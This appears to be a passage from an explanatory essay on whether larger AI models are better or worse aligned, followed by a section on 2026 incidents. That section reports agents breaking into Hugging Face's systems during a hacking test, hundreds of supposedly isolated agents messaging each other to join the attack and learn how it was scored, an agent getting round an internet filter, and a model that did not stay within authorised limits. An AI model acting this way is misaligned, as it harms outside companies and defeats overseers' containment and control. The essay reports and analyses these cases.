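The strongest objection to all four arguments is that ability and alignment have often improved together. OpenAI reported that on 5,214 user prompts, people who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. They were judging whether an answer was what the user would have wanted, which is close to the definition of alignment. Truthfulness fell with size in GPT-3 but rose with size in LLaMA. Alignment training had reduced earlier models' performance, but it had almost no effect on GPT-4's exam results. A model that understands a request is less likely to get it wrong by accident, and only a capable model can judge other models' answers against written rules.

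This argument has two weaknesses. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in both preference training and ability, so its lead can't show that ability alone made it better aligned. Following instructions well is also an advantage only if the instructions are harmless. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote far more of it than GPT-3 did.

On average, larger models make fewer mistakes caused by misunderstanding, and in most recent tests they also flatter and cheat less often. The evidence therefore does not favour the broad claim that larger models are worse aligned. The case for greater concern rests instead on what people let the models do and how well anyone can check the results.

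### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

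Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest real example of agents pursuing a score in a way their developer never intended. It also depended on ability, since GPT-3 could not have broken into a company's systems however badly OpenAI had designed its rewards. But nobody ran smaller models in the same conditions to see whether they would have attempted a break-in. The 2026 models also differed from earlier ones in how much reinforcement learning they had, which tools they could use and how long they worked unsupervised, and any of these may matter more than size.

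OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, before the public could use the model, but in the Hugging Face case the harm happened during the test itself. Once a model can act on the outside world, its developer needs to contain it securely before testing what it can do.
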